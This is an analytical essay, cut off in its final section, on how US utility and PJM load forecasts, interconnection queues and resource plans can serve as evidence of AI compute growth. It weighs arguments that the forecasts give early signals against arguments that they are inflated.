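# Utility load forecasts as evidence about the growth of AI compute

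## What utilities and grid operators publish about future demand

A load forecast is a utility's or grid operator's projection of how much power its customers will draw from the grid in future years. Load is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Utilities use these forecasts to decide which power plants and lines to build. US demand hardly grew for about two decades, until data centers began to raise it. Utilities now expect US peak load to grow by about 166 GW by 2030, a fifth of the 2025 peak, according to *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025), a report for the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group. Three years earlier, the equivalent figure was 24 GW. Data centers account for roughly 55% of the growth now expected, or some 90 GW.

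If utilities expect 90 GW of new data centers by 2030, forecasters can use that figure to estimate how much AI compute (the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models, measured in operations per second) will exist by then. A chip of a given design needs a roughly known amount of power to perform a given number of operations per second, and cooling takes additional power, so a site's power supply caps the compute it can hold. Converting gigawatts into compute also requires assumptions about chip efficiency and about how many of the data centers serve AI. Before that conversion, there is the difficulty that utilities' expectations appear in several kinds of document. Different people write them for different purposes, and a gigawatt in one often means something different from a gigawatt in another.

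### Three kinds of document

An integrated resource plan is a long-range plan that a utility files with its state regulator. In it, the utility forecasts load, usually ten to twenty years ahead, and proposes how to serve it. State rules set the interval between plans, commonly two or three years. According to *Get a Load of This* (Sward, Shwisberg and colleagues, 2025), a report from the energy nonprofit RMI, the regulator sets guidelines for forecasting, reviews the forecast, and later decides whether the utility can recover from customers the money it spent based on that forecast. The 121 plans examined in the report cover 48% of US electricity sales. In them, utilities proposed to add 260 GW of wind and solar and 84 GW of gas plants and retire 74 GW of coal between 2023 and 2035. Utilities forecast load growth of 7% over that period in the plans on file in January 2021, and 20% in those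 on file in December 2024.

An interconnection queue is the list of developers' pending requests for power at particular sites, but people easily mistake it for a forecast. It changes whenever somebody files or withdraws a request. Engineers use it to decide which sites to study next and what substations those sites would need, and these decisions don't require the total to be realistic. Wilson and Meyer think the American pipeline of large new loads "likely totals several hundred gigawatts", far above the 166 GW that utilities forecast from all sources together. Utilities arrive at the smaller number by leaving out or discounting projects they doubt. They do this with incomplete information, because developers generally don't tell one utility which sites they are considering in another's territory, so one planned data center may appear in several queues.

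Grid operators, which run the power system of a whole region, also publish forecasts. PJM, which covers 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, issues a 20-year forecast each January. According to the manual that governs the forecast, PJM (2026) uses it to set the peak loads behind capacity obligations, study reliability and plan regional transmission. Its use for capacity is contentious. PJM holds auctions in which power plants sell commitments to be available in a future year, and the more load PJM forecasts, the more commitments it buys at its customers' expense. In *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, an article in the trade outlet Utility Dive, Howland (2026) reported that in November 2026 state ratepayer advocates and PJM's market monitor asked it to postpone the December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that going ahead could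 cost consumers billions of dollars for nothing. Earlier that month, in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, Howland (2026) reported an estimate by analysts at the bank Jefferies that a special PJM purchase of power for data centers, first planned at 6,800 MW, might be as small as 630 MW because the region's utilities had lowered their large-load forecasts.

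Agreement among the three documents is not corroboration, because utility forecasts often feed into the grid operator's, as Sward and colleagues note. Dominion Energy, the Virginia utility, projects data centers separately from other commercial customers in its own forecast and also submits data center figures to PJM. A single campus in its territory can therefore appear in the utility's queue, its resource plan and PJM's regional total, all based only on what one developer has said.

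### How PJM builds its forecast

PJM publishes enough of its method for readers to follow it step by step. According to its *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026), PJM begins with separate statistical models of residential, commercial and industrial demand, which don't involve data centers. The residential model multiplies the number of customers, derived from household counts, by the average use per customer, which is estimated from the appliances people own, how efficient these are, household size and income. The commercial model combines equipment data with an economic index that weights service employment at 30%, services output at 30% and the working-age population at 40%. The industrial model uses output and the electricity required per unit of output. Moody's Analytics supplies the economic projections, and the consultancy Itron supplies the appliance data.

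From the sector models PJM computes three indexes of electricity use, for heating, cooling and everything else. It then fits 24 regressions for each of its zones, one per hour of the day. In outline, for a given hour:

Load = Σ aᵢ (calendarᵢ × Other) + Σ bⱼ (coldⱼ × Heating) + Σ cₖ (warmthₖ × Cooling)

The calendar terms mark months, weekdays and holidays. The cold and warmth terms account for temperature and conditions such as wind and cloud. The coefficients a, b and c come from fitting the equation to hourly loads since 2016.

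To forecast a peak, PJM also needs to simulate future weather. It takes the actual weather of every year from 1994 to 2024 and shifts each of the 31 patterns by up to six days in either direction, so that a heat wave that fell on a weekend is also simulated on a working day. This gives 31 × 13 = 403 simulated versions of each future year. PJM publishes the median peak as its forecast and uses the 90th percentile to study emergency conditions. The range of simulated peaks reflects differences in weather and doesn't account for the chance that planned data centers never get built, so its width doesn't show how confident PJM is about data center demand.

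A gigawatt of AI servers could not be predicted from the inputs to PJM's models, because a data center employs few people and its arrival has little to do with local household income. PJM therefore asks its member utilities each year about load changes of 50 MW or more that its models might miss, and it handles these separately. It first removes existing data centers from the historical data. In the American Electric Power (AEP) zone, for instance, PJM subtracted data center use from commercial sales and hourly loads before fitting the regressions. Otherwise, the regressions would have attributed some of the data centers' growth to other variables and projected it forward, and PJM would have counted that growth twice when it added the data centers the utility reported. PJM then forecasts the remaining load and adds the full data center load, both existing and expected.

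*Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*, by PJM analyst Mooney (2026), gives the example of a zone whose data centers drew nothing in 2021 and then 10, 30, 60 and 100 MW from 2022 to 2025. The utility expects them to reach 550 MW by 2031. In the official run, PJM fits the trend to the zone's load excluding data centers, then adds the expected data center load. In a comparison run, it leaves the data centers in the history, extends the trend and adds nothing. PJM calls the difference between the two runs the load "above embedded".

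| MW | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center load in the official forecast | 150 | 210 | 280 | 360 | 450 | 550 |
| Part that the old trend would have carried anyway | 115 | 140 | 165 | 190 | 215 | 240 |
| Load above embedded | 35 | 70 | 115 | 170 | 235 | 310 |

The middle row extends a straight line fitted to 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100 MW. The line climbs by 25 MW a year, reaching 115 MW in 2026 and 240 MW in 2031. PJM's real models are regressions on weather and the economy, so the embedded part is less tidy in practice. Both 550 and 310 are correct, but 550 is the total data center load and 310 is the part not already embedded in the trend. The table of adjustments that PJM publishes with its forecast contains the second kind of number, so someone forecasting AI compute who takes it for total data center load will underestimate that load. The size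 of the error varies by zone. The two figures are the same in the Allegheny Power zone, which has no data center history, but they differ in AEP's.

PJM's *Manual 19* (2026) describes the yearly schedule for this process. In July PJM sends utilities a request and a template. Utilities that plan to submit figures notify PJM by August 1. In September they submit the figures and present them to the Load Analysis Subcommittee, where PJM's members and other interested parties discuss the forecast. In November or December PJM shows what it has accepted, and in January it publishes the forecast. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) reported that 12 utilities presented on September 29, 2026, for the forecast due in January 2027. By then PJM also required utilities to ask customers about duplicate requests and to give state regulators a chance to comment.

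The January 2026 forecast uses data center figures that utilities submitted in September 2025. It stands until January 2027, when those figures will be about 16 months old.

### From inquiry to drawn power

Data center projects go through fairly standard stages. The developer makes an inquiry, and the utility studies what lines and substations the site would need. The two sides may then sign a preliminary letter and, later, an electric service agreement, a contract for power that often includes minimum payments. Construction follows, then energization, when the site first takes power. Demand then ramps up over several years as the owner fills the building with equipment.

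PJM's manual defines the middle stages of this sequence. An electric service obligation is a binding commitment by the customer to build the facility, use the power and pay the associated charges. A construction commitment binds the utility to build the equipment that will serve the load, and the customer has contributed to the cost. PJM treats a project with either commitment as "firm" if money has been committed to it, and counts only firm projects in the near-term years that its capacity auctions cover. The evidence for firm status varies by utility. In *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025), it is a construction commitment with a deposit at Exelon's utilities, a signed service agreement at PPL in Pennsylvania, and a contract or actual construction at FirstEnergy. Projects still under study do not count as firm.

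Wilson and Meyer recommend that forecasters track five of the ways a project's actual electricity use can differ from its request: whether it gets built, when it starts, how much of the requested peak it needs once complete, how fast it ramps up, and how its use varies over the hours of the day and year. They reviewed more than two dozen forecasts from around the US and found that these describe and assess large loads inconsistently.

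Suppose a developer requests 1,000 MW for a campus that will start up in 2028, then signs an agreement for 800 MW. The full request goes into the queue, and the 800 MW is the contracted figure, but the campus's actual demand will differ from both. For its 2026 forecast, PJM assumed that a data center draws 70% of its requested capacity and takes at least three years to reach that level, unless a utility could support a different assumption. Based on the original request, the campus would count as 700 MW, and not before 2031. Exelon's utilities also assumed 70%, but with ramps of five or eight years. A total compiled from press reports might count the campus as 1,000 MW in 2028.

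It is hard to find out afterwards which of these figures was most accurate. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes an unusual filing in which the US Department of Energy argued for the ability to track continuously whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". The department was concerned with who pays for new power plants, but the same records would be very useful to AI forecasters. PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) makes a start by comparing past large-load adjustments with the loads that utilities measured.

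Peak load is the highest load in a season or year, and it determines how much generating and network capacity the system needs. Energy is the total electricity that customers use over time, measured in terawatt-hours. The load factor is average load divided by peak load. If the 700 MW campus had a load factor of 80%, it would average 560 MW and use about 4.9 terawatt-hours a year. Wilson and Meyer instead divide average load by the facility's capacity, which gives a lower figure for a site that never uses its full connection.

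Peak load and energy use can grow at quite different rates. In the forecast that PJM (2026) posted on January 14, the summer peak grows by 3.6% a year over the next decade and energy use by 5.3%. The energy figures imply that average load rises from about 98 GW in 2026 to 164 GW in 2036, while the summer peak rises from 156 to 222 GW. The region's load factor, the ratio of average to peak load, therefore rises from roughly 62% to 74%. Both loads grow by about 66 GW, so PJM expects the new demand to be about as high in an average hour as at the summer peak. Data centers that run day and night would produce that pattern, although electric vehicles that charge away from the peak may also contribute. For compute, the peak figure is closer to how many chips operators have installed and switched on, and the energy figure is closer to how heavily they use them over the year.

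### What counts as independent evidence

PJM's documents often use the word "independent". Mooney (2026), in *Inputs and Modeling*, writes that PJM "independently produces" its forecast, and PJM has hired a consultancy, Charles River Associates (2026), to prepare what the project description calls an independent forecast of data center load. In both cases the word means that somebody other than the utilities does the work. That is reasonable for a planner to want, but an AI forecaster needs evidence that is independent of existing projections of AI demand. Charles River Associates starts from national demand for AI and other computing, then tests this against limits on power, semiconductors and supply chains. When PJM reviewed the utilities' requests in November 2025, it compared them with national projections from Deloitte, BCG, McKinsey and others, which an AI forecaster may well have read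 already.

For the purpose of judging AI growth, a load forecast is independent evidence to the extent that it contains information that did not come from the sources the forecaster already uses, mainly chip sales and the spending plans of large technology companies. Probability gives a more exact version. Call what the forecaster already knows K and the utility's forecast F. On learning F, the forecaster should multiply the odds of fast growth in compute against slow growth by

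P(F | fast growth, K) / P(F | slow growth, K)

If a utility based its forecast on company announcements we already know about, it would have published much the same forecast whether AI compute was going to grow quickly or slowly. The forecast then adds almost no evidence about growth, however many gigawatts it contains. It can be strong evidence if it reflects something we didn't already know, such as a signed agreement with minimum payments for a site that nobody has announced.

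Real load forecasts are mixtures, so their value as evidence is a matter of degree. It also depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who knows AI only through chip makers' earnings might learn a good deal from a utility's list of service agreements, while an analyst who already follows building permits and satellite images of construction sites would probably recognize most of the campuses on it.

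## The case that load forecasts are early evidence of AI growth

Anyone who wants to run a gigawatt of AI chips in 2029 has to arrange the electricity in advance, which in most of the United States means applying to a utility. The application often comes years before the chips, and the utility usually keeps it confidential. People who see load forecasts as early evidence therefore argue that utilities know things about the growth of AI compute that an analyst reading chip makers' accounts can't know yet. They usually start with how steeply the forecasts have risen.

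### From 24 GW to 166 GW

The national figures come from Grid Strategies, a power-sector consultancy that has added up the country's load forecasts once a year since 2023. It uses Form 714, on which the utilities and grid operators that plan for an area report their forecasts to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). For *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) used filings from 66 entities. They added up the summer peaks, using their own judgment to leave out areas that lie inside other areas, to avoid counting loads twice. They also had to deal with numerous errors, such as figures in the wrong units, because FERC doesn't appear to check the forecasts. Where a planner had published a newer forecast since filing, they used that.

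The 2025 edition compares four years of filings over the same five-year span, 2025 to 2030. The forecast rose from 24 GW in the 2022 filings to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. The last two figures are not quite comparable, because the 2024 figure uses filings only, while the 2025 figure includes a 16 GW update for SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States.

| Forecasts from | Five-year growth, filings alone | With planners' later updates |
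|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 GW | not compiled |
| 2023 | 38 GW | not compiled |
| 2024 | 64 GW | about 127 GW (2024 to 2029) |
| 2025 | about 150 GW | 166 GW |

The right-hand column shows that the apparent rise from 64 to 166 GW in 2025 was partly the filings catching up with forecasts that planners had already published. By December 2024, *Strategic Industries Surging* (Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich, 2024) had found 61 GW of updates missing from the filings, 37 GW of it in Texas, so planners had published most of the increase by the end of that year. The 2023 filings also lagged. *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over* (Wilson and Zimmerman, 2023) reported that expected five-year growth had risen from 2.6% to 4.7% in a year, and warned that 4.7% was probably too low because several utilities had raised their forecasts since filing.

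Grid Strategies has published three editions of its load growth report so far, each in November or December. The newest on its web page, *Load Growth Forecast Reports*, is the 2025 report, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The 166 GW includes about 90 GW for data centers, about 30 GW for factories, perhaps 10 GW for oil, gas and mining, and roughly 30 GW for everything else, including electric vehicles and heating. Wilson and colleagues estimated this split from planning documents covering about 90% of national load. They think utilities have overstated the data center part by some 25 GW. They also note that no public utility forecast tracks AI separately, so an AI forecaster has to guess what share of the 90 GW will power AI chips. McKinsey, cited in the 2024 edition, expected AI to make up 70% of new data center demand between 2023 and 2030. Applied to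 the 90 GW, that share would put AI at around 63 GW.

### What a utility learns before other people

Load forecasts could signal AI growth early because grid equipment takes longer to get than chips do. Gramlich's 2024 slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over* (also the title of the 2023 report), gave waits of about 120 to 210 weeks (2.3 to 4 years) for large transformers and 70 to 290 weeks for high-voltage circuit breakers. New power plants take about five years on average from connection request to operation, and big transmission lines take six to ten. The data center itself may take only one or two years to build. A utility might therefore hear about a project only a year or two ahead where the grid has spare capacity, but the customer must ask much earlier where somebody has to build a plant or a line first. The warning should therefore lengthen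 as spare capacity runs out.

Utilities also hear about projects that have not been publicly announced. In late 2023 Georgia Power added nearly 4 GW to its forecast of winter peak load. It told regulators that some individual projects exceeded 1 GW, but it kept the split between data centers and factories confidential. Outsiders could learn from the filing that very large projects were planned in Georgia, even though they couldn't find those projects in the news.

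The gap between what utilities forecast and what outsiders can find is a rough measure of how much of this private knowledge exists nationally. Cleanview, a company that tracks individual data center projects, listed about 60 GW scheduled to start operating before 2030 when Wilson and colleagues consulted its database in October 2025. The utilities' forecasts added up to about 90 GW. Any unannounced projects that utilities know about would be in the 30 GW difference, but so would duplicate requests, projects that will never be built, and any public projects that Cleanview missed. The size of the gap doesn't show which of these it contains. A researcher could learn more by checking how many of the projects in a confidential addition, such as Georgia Power's, have since become public.

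Financial commitments are a better filter than confidentiality. Indiana Michigan Power requires a new data center of 70 MW or more to sign for at least 12 years after it has ramped up, and to pay for at least 80% of its contracted capacity even if it uses less. In 2025 Dominion proposed that large customers, with some exemptions, post collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1,000 MW campus. A company that thought demand for AI was about to stall would be reluctant to sign on those terms, so a signed contract is some evidence of fast growth. The evidence is limited because $1.5 billion is a small part of the cost of filling such a campus with chips, and a company that is unsure about AI might still sign to keep the option of building.

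In mid-2025, American Electric Power (AEP), the parent of Indiana Michigan Power, told investors that customers had committed to 24 GW of new load by 2030, while requests to connect to its system stood at about 190 GW. Counting only committed load therefore removes roughly seven-eighths of the requests. Someone defending load forecasts would say that critics who mock the 190 GW are attacking a number no careful planner uses, and that the important figure was the 24 GW.

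The committed figure has since grown very quickly. According to Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, AEP's contracted large loads had jumped 22%, to 84 GW, by late October 2026. Of the roughly 15 GW of new contracts, 10.4 GW is for a single data center that the developer SB Energy is planning in Ohio. The contracts will ramp up over years, so the 84 GW can't simply replace the old 24 GW as an estimate for 2030. American Electric Power's *AEP Reports Third-Quarter 2026 Earnings, Expands Capital Plan and Increases Growth Outlook* (2026) also committed the company to more construction. This is a further sign that its managers believe the contracts, though a regulated utility has an incentive to favor growth because it earns a return on what it builds. For AI forecasters, the concentration matters because one customer accounts for two thirds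 of the quarter's increase, which therefore reflects that customer's plans more than demand in general.

The last argument is that state regulators scrutinize utilities' forecasts. In these reviews, the utility's witnesses testify under oath and opponents can demand data, which does bring out useful facts. When Duke Energy added another gigawatt to its forecast for the Carolinas in November 2023, its supplementary testimony was public. It was also public that Duke had cut the expected load of each large site by 30% to 60% to allow for uncertainty and double counting. In a Virginia case in 2025, Dominion disclosed in answer to a written question that its large data centers had run at a load factor of 82% the year before. In Georgia, commission staff testified on Georgia Power's forecast in 2024, and Wilson and colleagues describe a forecast designed to have a 95% probability of being too high,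 because the utility was guarding against a shortage of capacity.

A reader who knows about Georgia Power's margin can correct for it, which is an advantage over a developer's press release. But this scrutiny applies to resource plans, one utility at a time. The Form 714 filings behind the 166 GW national total don't get it. Some of the numbers in them have been through a hearing and others haven't, and the total doesn't show what share has.

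### How AI forecasters have used power evidence

AI forecasters have mostly estimated compute first, worked out the power it would need, and then looked at utility forecasts. The best-known example is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner extrapolated the growth of the largest training clusters, the groups of chips that train a single model, to about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. The 2030 cluster would take more than a fifth of US electricity production. He then noted that utilities had raised their forecast of five-year growth from 2.6% to 4.7%, figures that Wilson and Zimmerman had published six months earlier. He took the increase as a sign that utilities had barely begun to account for AI, and argued that their forecasts were late and far too low.

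He did treat another kind of power evidence as early, the scramble among companies to secure power contracts and transformers for the rest of the decade. That scramble eventually raises a utility's forecast, so an analyst who can see the contracts directly gains little from waiting for the forecast.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI (August 2024), examined whether training runs could keep growing at their recent pace until 2030. On trend, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 5,000 times as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training drew about 27 MW. More efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer runs would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

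Epoch AI's "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" projects growth in training compute from the record of past training runs, then estimates how much power could be available. It judges that a single campus of 1 to 5 GW would be possible by 2030, partly because the utility company NextEra had indicated that it could find sites for 1 GW data centers but would struggle to find one for 5 GW. For a training run spread over many sites, the estimate is 2 to 45 GW. Utilities' statements entered this calculation as a limit on how far compute could grow, not as a reason to expect growth.

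*Scaling Intelligence* (August 2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute funded by the electricity industry, estimated that a leading training run would need more than 4 GW by 2030. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was already receiving requests from individual customers for as much as 4 GW, according to a December 2024 report by Wilson and colleagues. By October 2025, Cleanview had counted sixteen data centers of at least 1 GW due to come online in 2026 and 2027, with a combined demand of nearly 30 GW, or an average of just under 2 GW each. A 4 GW run would use less than 5% of the 90 GW that utilities expected data centers to add by 2030.

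The two sets of numbers are consistent, even though one comes from the trend in training runs and the other from developers' applications. I think this agreement is only modest evidence, because a 90 GW national forecast leaves room for one or more 4 GW runs even if utilities have overstated the total by half. The large requests are stronger evidence, because a 4 GW customer would have been unheard of in 2022. Even so, a developer may want a 4 GW campus to serve users of existing models, and a lab may split one training run between several campuses, so a campus and a training run of the same size may be unrelated.

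### Did utilities move first?

If load forecasts are an early signal, they should have risen before chip sales and company spending did. Chip sales turned upward in the middle of 2023. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, reported data center revenue of $4.3 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2023, $10.3 billion for the next quarter and $18.4 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2024. Annual capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose later, from about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023 to more than $200 billion in 2024.

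At first sight, utility forecasts rose before both. According to Wilson and Zimmerman, most of the forecasts filed in 2023 dated from late 2022 or early 2023, and a few may have dated from mid-2022. Those filings already contained the increase from 2.6% to 4.7%, so it came several months before Nvidia's jump.

However, much of the increase had causes other than AI. The largest part was in Texas, where ERCOT expected 7.4 GW of new large loads, about half from industrial plants and half from "large flexible loads", which are commonly cryptocurrency miners. In the Carolinas and Georgia, vehicle and battery factories contributed as well as data centers. Dominion, which serves the largest data center market in the world, forecast rapid growth in its May 2023 plan, but it listed the move to cloud computing first among the causes and AI last, after smartphone apps and 5G. Boston Consulting Group's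 estimate from the period, which Wilson and Zimmerman used as a benchmark, was that data centers would grow from 17 to 45 GW by 2030, with just 2 GW of that from generative AI in the base case. An investor who bet on AI chips after seeing the filings in the spring of 2023 would have done very well, but the filings would not have been a good reason for the bet.

The forecast increases that clearly involved AI-sized projects came after chip sales rose in mid-2023. Georgia Power filed an increase of 4 GW in October 2023, and Duke filed one of 1 GW in November. PJM's January 2024 forecast was 14% higher at the 15-year mark than the previous year's. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, filed the same 2030 peak in 2024 as in 2023, about 90 GW, then published a far higher forecast during 2024 and filed 139 GW in 2025. The increases came one or two quarters after the rise in chip sales in the quickest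 cases, and about two years after it in ERCOT's filings.

Part of the delay comes from how planners assemble forecasts. MISO, which runs the grid in 15 states from Minnesota to Louisiana, relied on its members' own forecasts, and in 2023 it raised its expected peak for 2028 by only 0.3%. Over the same year, requests to MISO for fast-tracked grid projects to connect new loads almost doubled. These requests were an early signal that the forecast did not yet reflect. Forecasters who want early evidence of AI growth should probably use connection requests, despite the many duplicates, and treat load forecasts as later confirmation.

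The people who compile the national count also seem to have had little advance notice. John Wilson, who has worked on every edition, recalled thinking that the 2023 projection was "huge", according to Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years*. That projection was 38 GW, and it came out about a year after ChatGPT. In 2022 planners expected the national peak to grow by 18 GW by 2025, and by 2025 they put that growth at 25 GW. The 2022 forecasts gave no sign that utilities knew what was coming. By the end of 2024 it was hard to attend an industry conference without hearing about rising demand, Gramlich told Utility Dive.

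Utility forecasts do a little better as early evidence when compared with company spending, because Georgia Power's update came a few months before the spending of 2024. But by then the large technology companies were already telling investors to expect higher spending, so the update gave very little early warning.

Load forecasts might be early in another sense, because they look further ahead. A chip maker's accounts cover the last quarter and perhaps the next one, and technology companies give guidance about a year ahead, while utilities publish forecasts for 2030. Even utilities that are slow to revise their forecasts can therefore provide information about 2030 before anyone else does.

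A later chip-based estimate gives some support to the view that load forecasts are early evidence of AI growth. In December 2024, Wilson and colleagues found that utilities were forecasting more than 90 GW of data center growth through 2029, while technology analysts' estimates ranged from 10 to 65 GW. The highest of those estimates came from TD Cowen, whose analysts worked from expected chip shipments. In July 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) reported that the research firm BloombergNEF had modeled total US data center demand of about 118 GW in 2030 and 207 GW in 2033. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) estimates that data centers already use 4% to 5% of US electricity, which is 20 to 25 GW on average. Subtracting that from BloombergNEF's 2030 figure leaves growth of somewhat more than 90 GW, roughly what utilities had forecast about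 19 months earlier, when most analysts thought it far too high.

EPRI has also raised its projections, with new scenarios in which data centers use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, a range 60% higher than its previous one. But EPRI built them from operating capacity, construction and announced plans, which overlap with what utilities know, so the scenarios are weaker confirmation than a model that starts from chips.

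I would not put too much weight on a single match. BloombergNEF and TD Cowen may define demand differently, and the subtraction mixes an average with what may be a peak. A more serious problem is that both sides of the comparison are forecasts. Utilities could have reached 90 GW by double-counting some projects, and AI demand could then have grown enough to make the inflated number look reasonable. On the dates alone, load forecasts turned between a few months and two years after chip sales did, and they may have preceded chip-based estimates of 2030 demand by about a year and a half.

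## The case that load forecasts are inflated

Most critics of the load forecasts accept that data center growth is real, but argue that the totals are too high for reasons unrelated to AI. They also argue that the errors mostly run in the same direction, so adding up more utilities doesn't cancel them. For example, *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand*, a 2026 RMI brief by Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg, reports that data centers had asked AEP Ohio for 30,000 MW in 2024. Serving them all would have more than tripled the utility's peak load.

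The worry has spread beyond environmental and consumer groups. In September 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bipartisan bill to improve demand forecasting. EPSA, the trade association for owners of competitive power plants, welcomed the bill in *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026). These owners have mixed interests, because high forecasts raise the price of the capacity they sell but also encourage regulated utilities to build competing plants.

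### Duplicate requests

Developers can request power long before they commit to anything, and a request costs little. According to London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a developer doesn't have to decide whether to sign a service agreement until the utility has given it a cost and a date. A former Texas utility commissioner said that if a place in the queue costs less than it is worth to a developer that might need it, "you'll buy queue positions all day long."

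An example with invented numbers illustrates the strong incentive to file multiple requests. Suppose a developer wants one campus, and each possible site has a 50% chance of getting power on time, which is worth $100 million. The first request is worth $50 million. The second matters only if the first fails, so it is worth $25 million, and each further request is worth half as much as the one before. The developer should file nine requests if each costs $100,000, and four if each costs $5 million. A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centers under construction, so the real ratio may be similar.

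Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, regard filing several requests at once as rational risk management by data center developers who can't be sure of power, prices or permits. They compare it with the queues for new generators, where wind, solar and storage developers have long done the same and fewer than a quarter of projects have reached operation.

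Duplication can also happen when every developer files only once. Three developers may each plan a campus for the same technology company, hoping to win its business and sincerely expecting to build. Meta's former energy strategy director has said that technology companies receive multiple bids for the same project. Asking each developer about its other sites would not catch these duplicates.

Duplicates inflate a forecast only if forecasters count them at too high a probability. Suppose the developer of a 500 MW campus has applied to five utilities. If each utility gives the request a 20% chance, the five forecasts together contain 500 MW, which is correct. If each gives it 50%, they contain 1,250 MW. A utility can't easily tell which probability is right, because it doesn't know about the other four requests. St. John interviewed the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey for the Canary Media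 article *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem*. Koomey thought developers might approach five or more utilities for a single project, and noted that there is no public national register for matching up the requests.

Forecasters discount requests, sometimes heavily. In 2025 ERCOT cut 62 GW from the 2030 figures that its transmission companies had submitted, and Wilson and colleagues still counted 53 GW of growth in its peak demand by 2030. A published forecast therefore depends on a discount that planners chose with very little experience of how many such projects fall through, and duplicate requests alone don't prove that the forecast is too high.

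PJM's new rule that utilities must ask customers about duplicate requests should help if the answers are accurate. But even honest applicants may give wrong answers. John Wilson of Grid Strategies told Utility Dive that a few top executives may know a company's real plans while the staff who deal with the utility do not.

### Returns on capital and the fear of shortage

Utilities have a financial reason to accept high load forecasts. A regulated utility earns a return on the money it has invested in plants and lines, and customers pay that return through their bills. If a utility spends $1 billion on a gas plant, raises half from shareholders, and is allowed to earn 10% on that half, the shareholders earn about $50 million in the first year. If the data centers that justified the plant never arrive, other customers keep paying for it, provided the regulator judges that the decision was prudent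 when the utility made it. London Economics concluded that such a utility has little reason to be skeptical of a request for power, although the risk of an unfavorable review restrains it somewhat.

PJM's rules add to the incentive to inflate forecasts. PJM spreads half the cost of major regional lines over its whole territory, as the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state agency that represents residential customers, noted in a letter and comments to PJM, *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025). A utility that overstates its load therefore passes part of the cost to other utilities' customers.

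Some of the objections come from the data center industry. In 2024 Microsoft told Georgia's regulators that Georgia Power was probably overstating near-term load, partly by counting projects that hadn't chosen a location. Microsoft wanted the state to approve only what known projects with firm commitments required. Microsoft wasn't a neutral party, since it pays Georgia Power's rates and has climate goals that new gas plants would make harder to meet, but it knew how data center companies choose their sites.

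Planners also have a reason to aim high that doesn't involve profit. A shortage can mean blackouts, while a surplus means higher bills spread over many customers and years. Call the cost of being one gigawatt short S and the cost of one gigawatt too many E. Someone who wants to minimize the expected cost should plan for a level of load that demand will stay below with probability

S / (S + E)

If a shortage is 19 times as costly as a surplus, a utility should plan for enough capacity to have a 95% chance of meeting demand. Georgia Power planned to that 95% level, so its planners acted as if they believed roughly that ratio. This is a sensible way to run a power system, but it adds a safety margin to the utility's best guess, and someone forecasting AI compute needs the best guess.

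The margins also grow when somebody adds forecasts together. If ten utilities each expect 5 GW of new load, with a standard deviation of 2 GW, each one's 95% level is about 8.3 GW, and the ten cautious forecasts sum to 83 GW. If the errors were independent, the 95% level for the combined load would be only about 60 GW. The gap would be smaller in practice because a boom or slump in AI would affect all ten utilities together. It is also unclear how many utilities plan as Georgia Power does.

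These incentives can't explain why five-year forecasts rose from 24 to 166 GW in three years. Utilities also earned returns on capital and feared blackouts in 2022, and the forecasts they filed that year turned out to be too low for 2025. The incentives may explain why utilities don't push back on requests, but most of the increase must have come from the requests themselves.

### The chip supply test

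Mechanisms show only that forecasts could be too high. To find out whether they are, someone has to compare them with a quantity that utilities don't control, and London Economics chose the world's output of AI chips. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned the study. It is a legal nonprofit that opposes new gas plants and pipelines in the South, and lower load forecasts would weaken the case for building them. The consultancy worked in four steps:

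1. It added up the data center forecasts that grid operators and utilities had published for areas with 77% of US generating capacity, using the low case where they gave a range. The total rose from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, or by about 57 GW.
2. It estimated the power a data center needs for each AI chip, including cooling, storage and networking, at a little over 1,500 W in 2025 and 1,750 W in 2030.
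3. It divided the yearly growth in load by the power per chip, which gave an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.
4. It estimated world output, starting from the 3.85 million data center chips that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It let output grow by 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year to 2028 and 7.6% a year after that, reaching 7.9 million in 2030.

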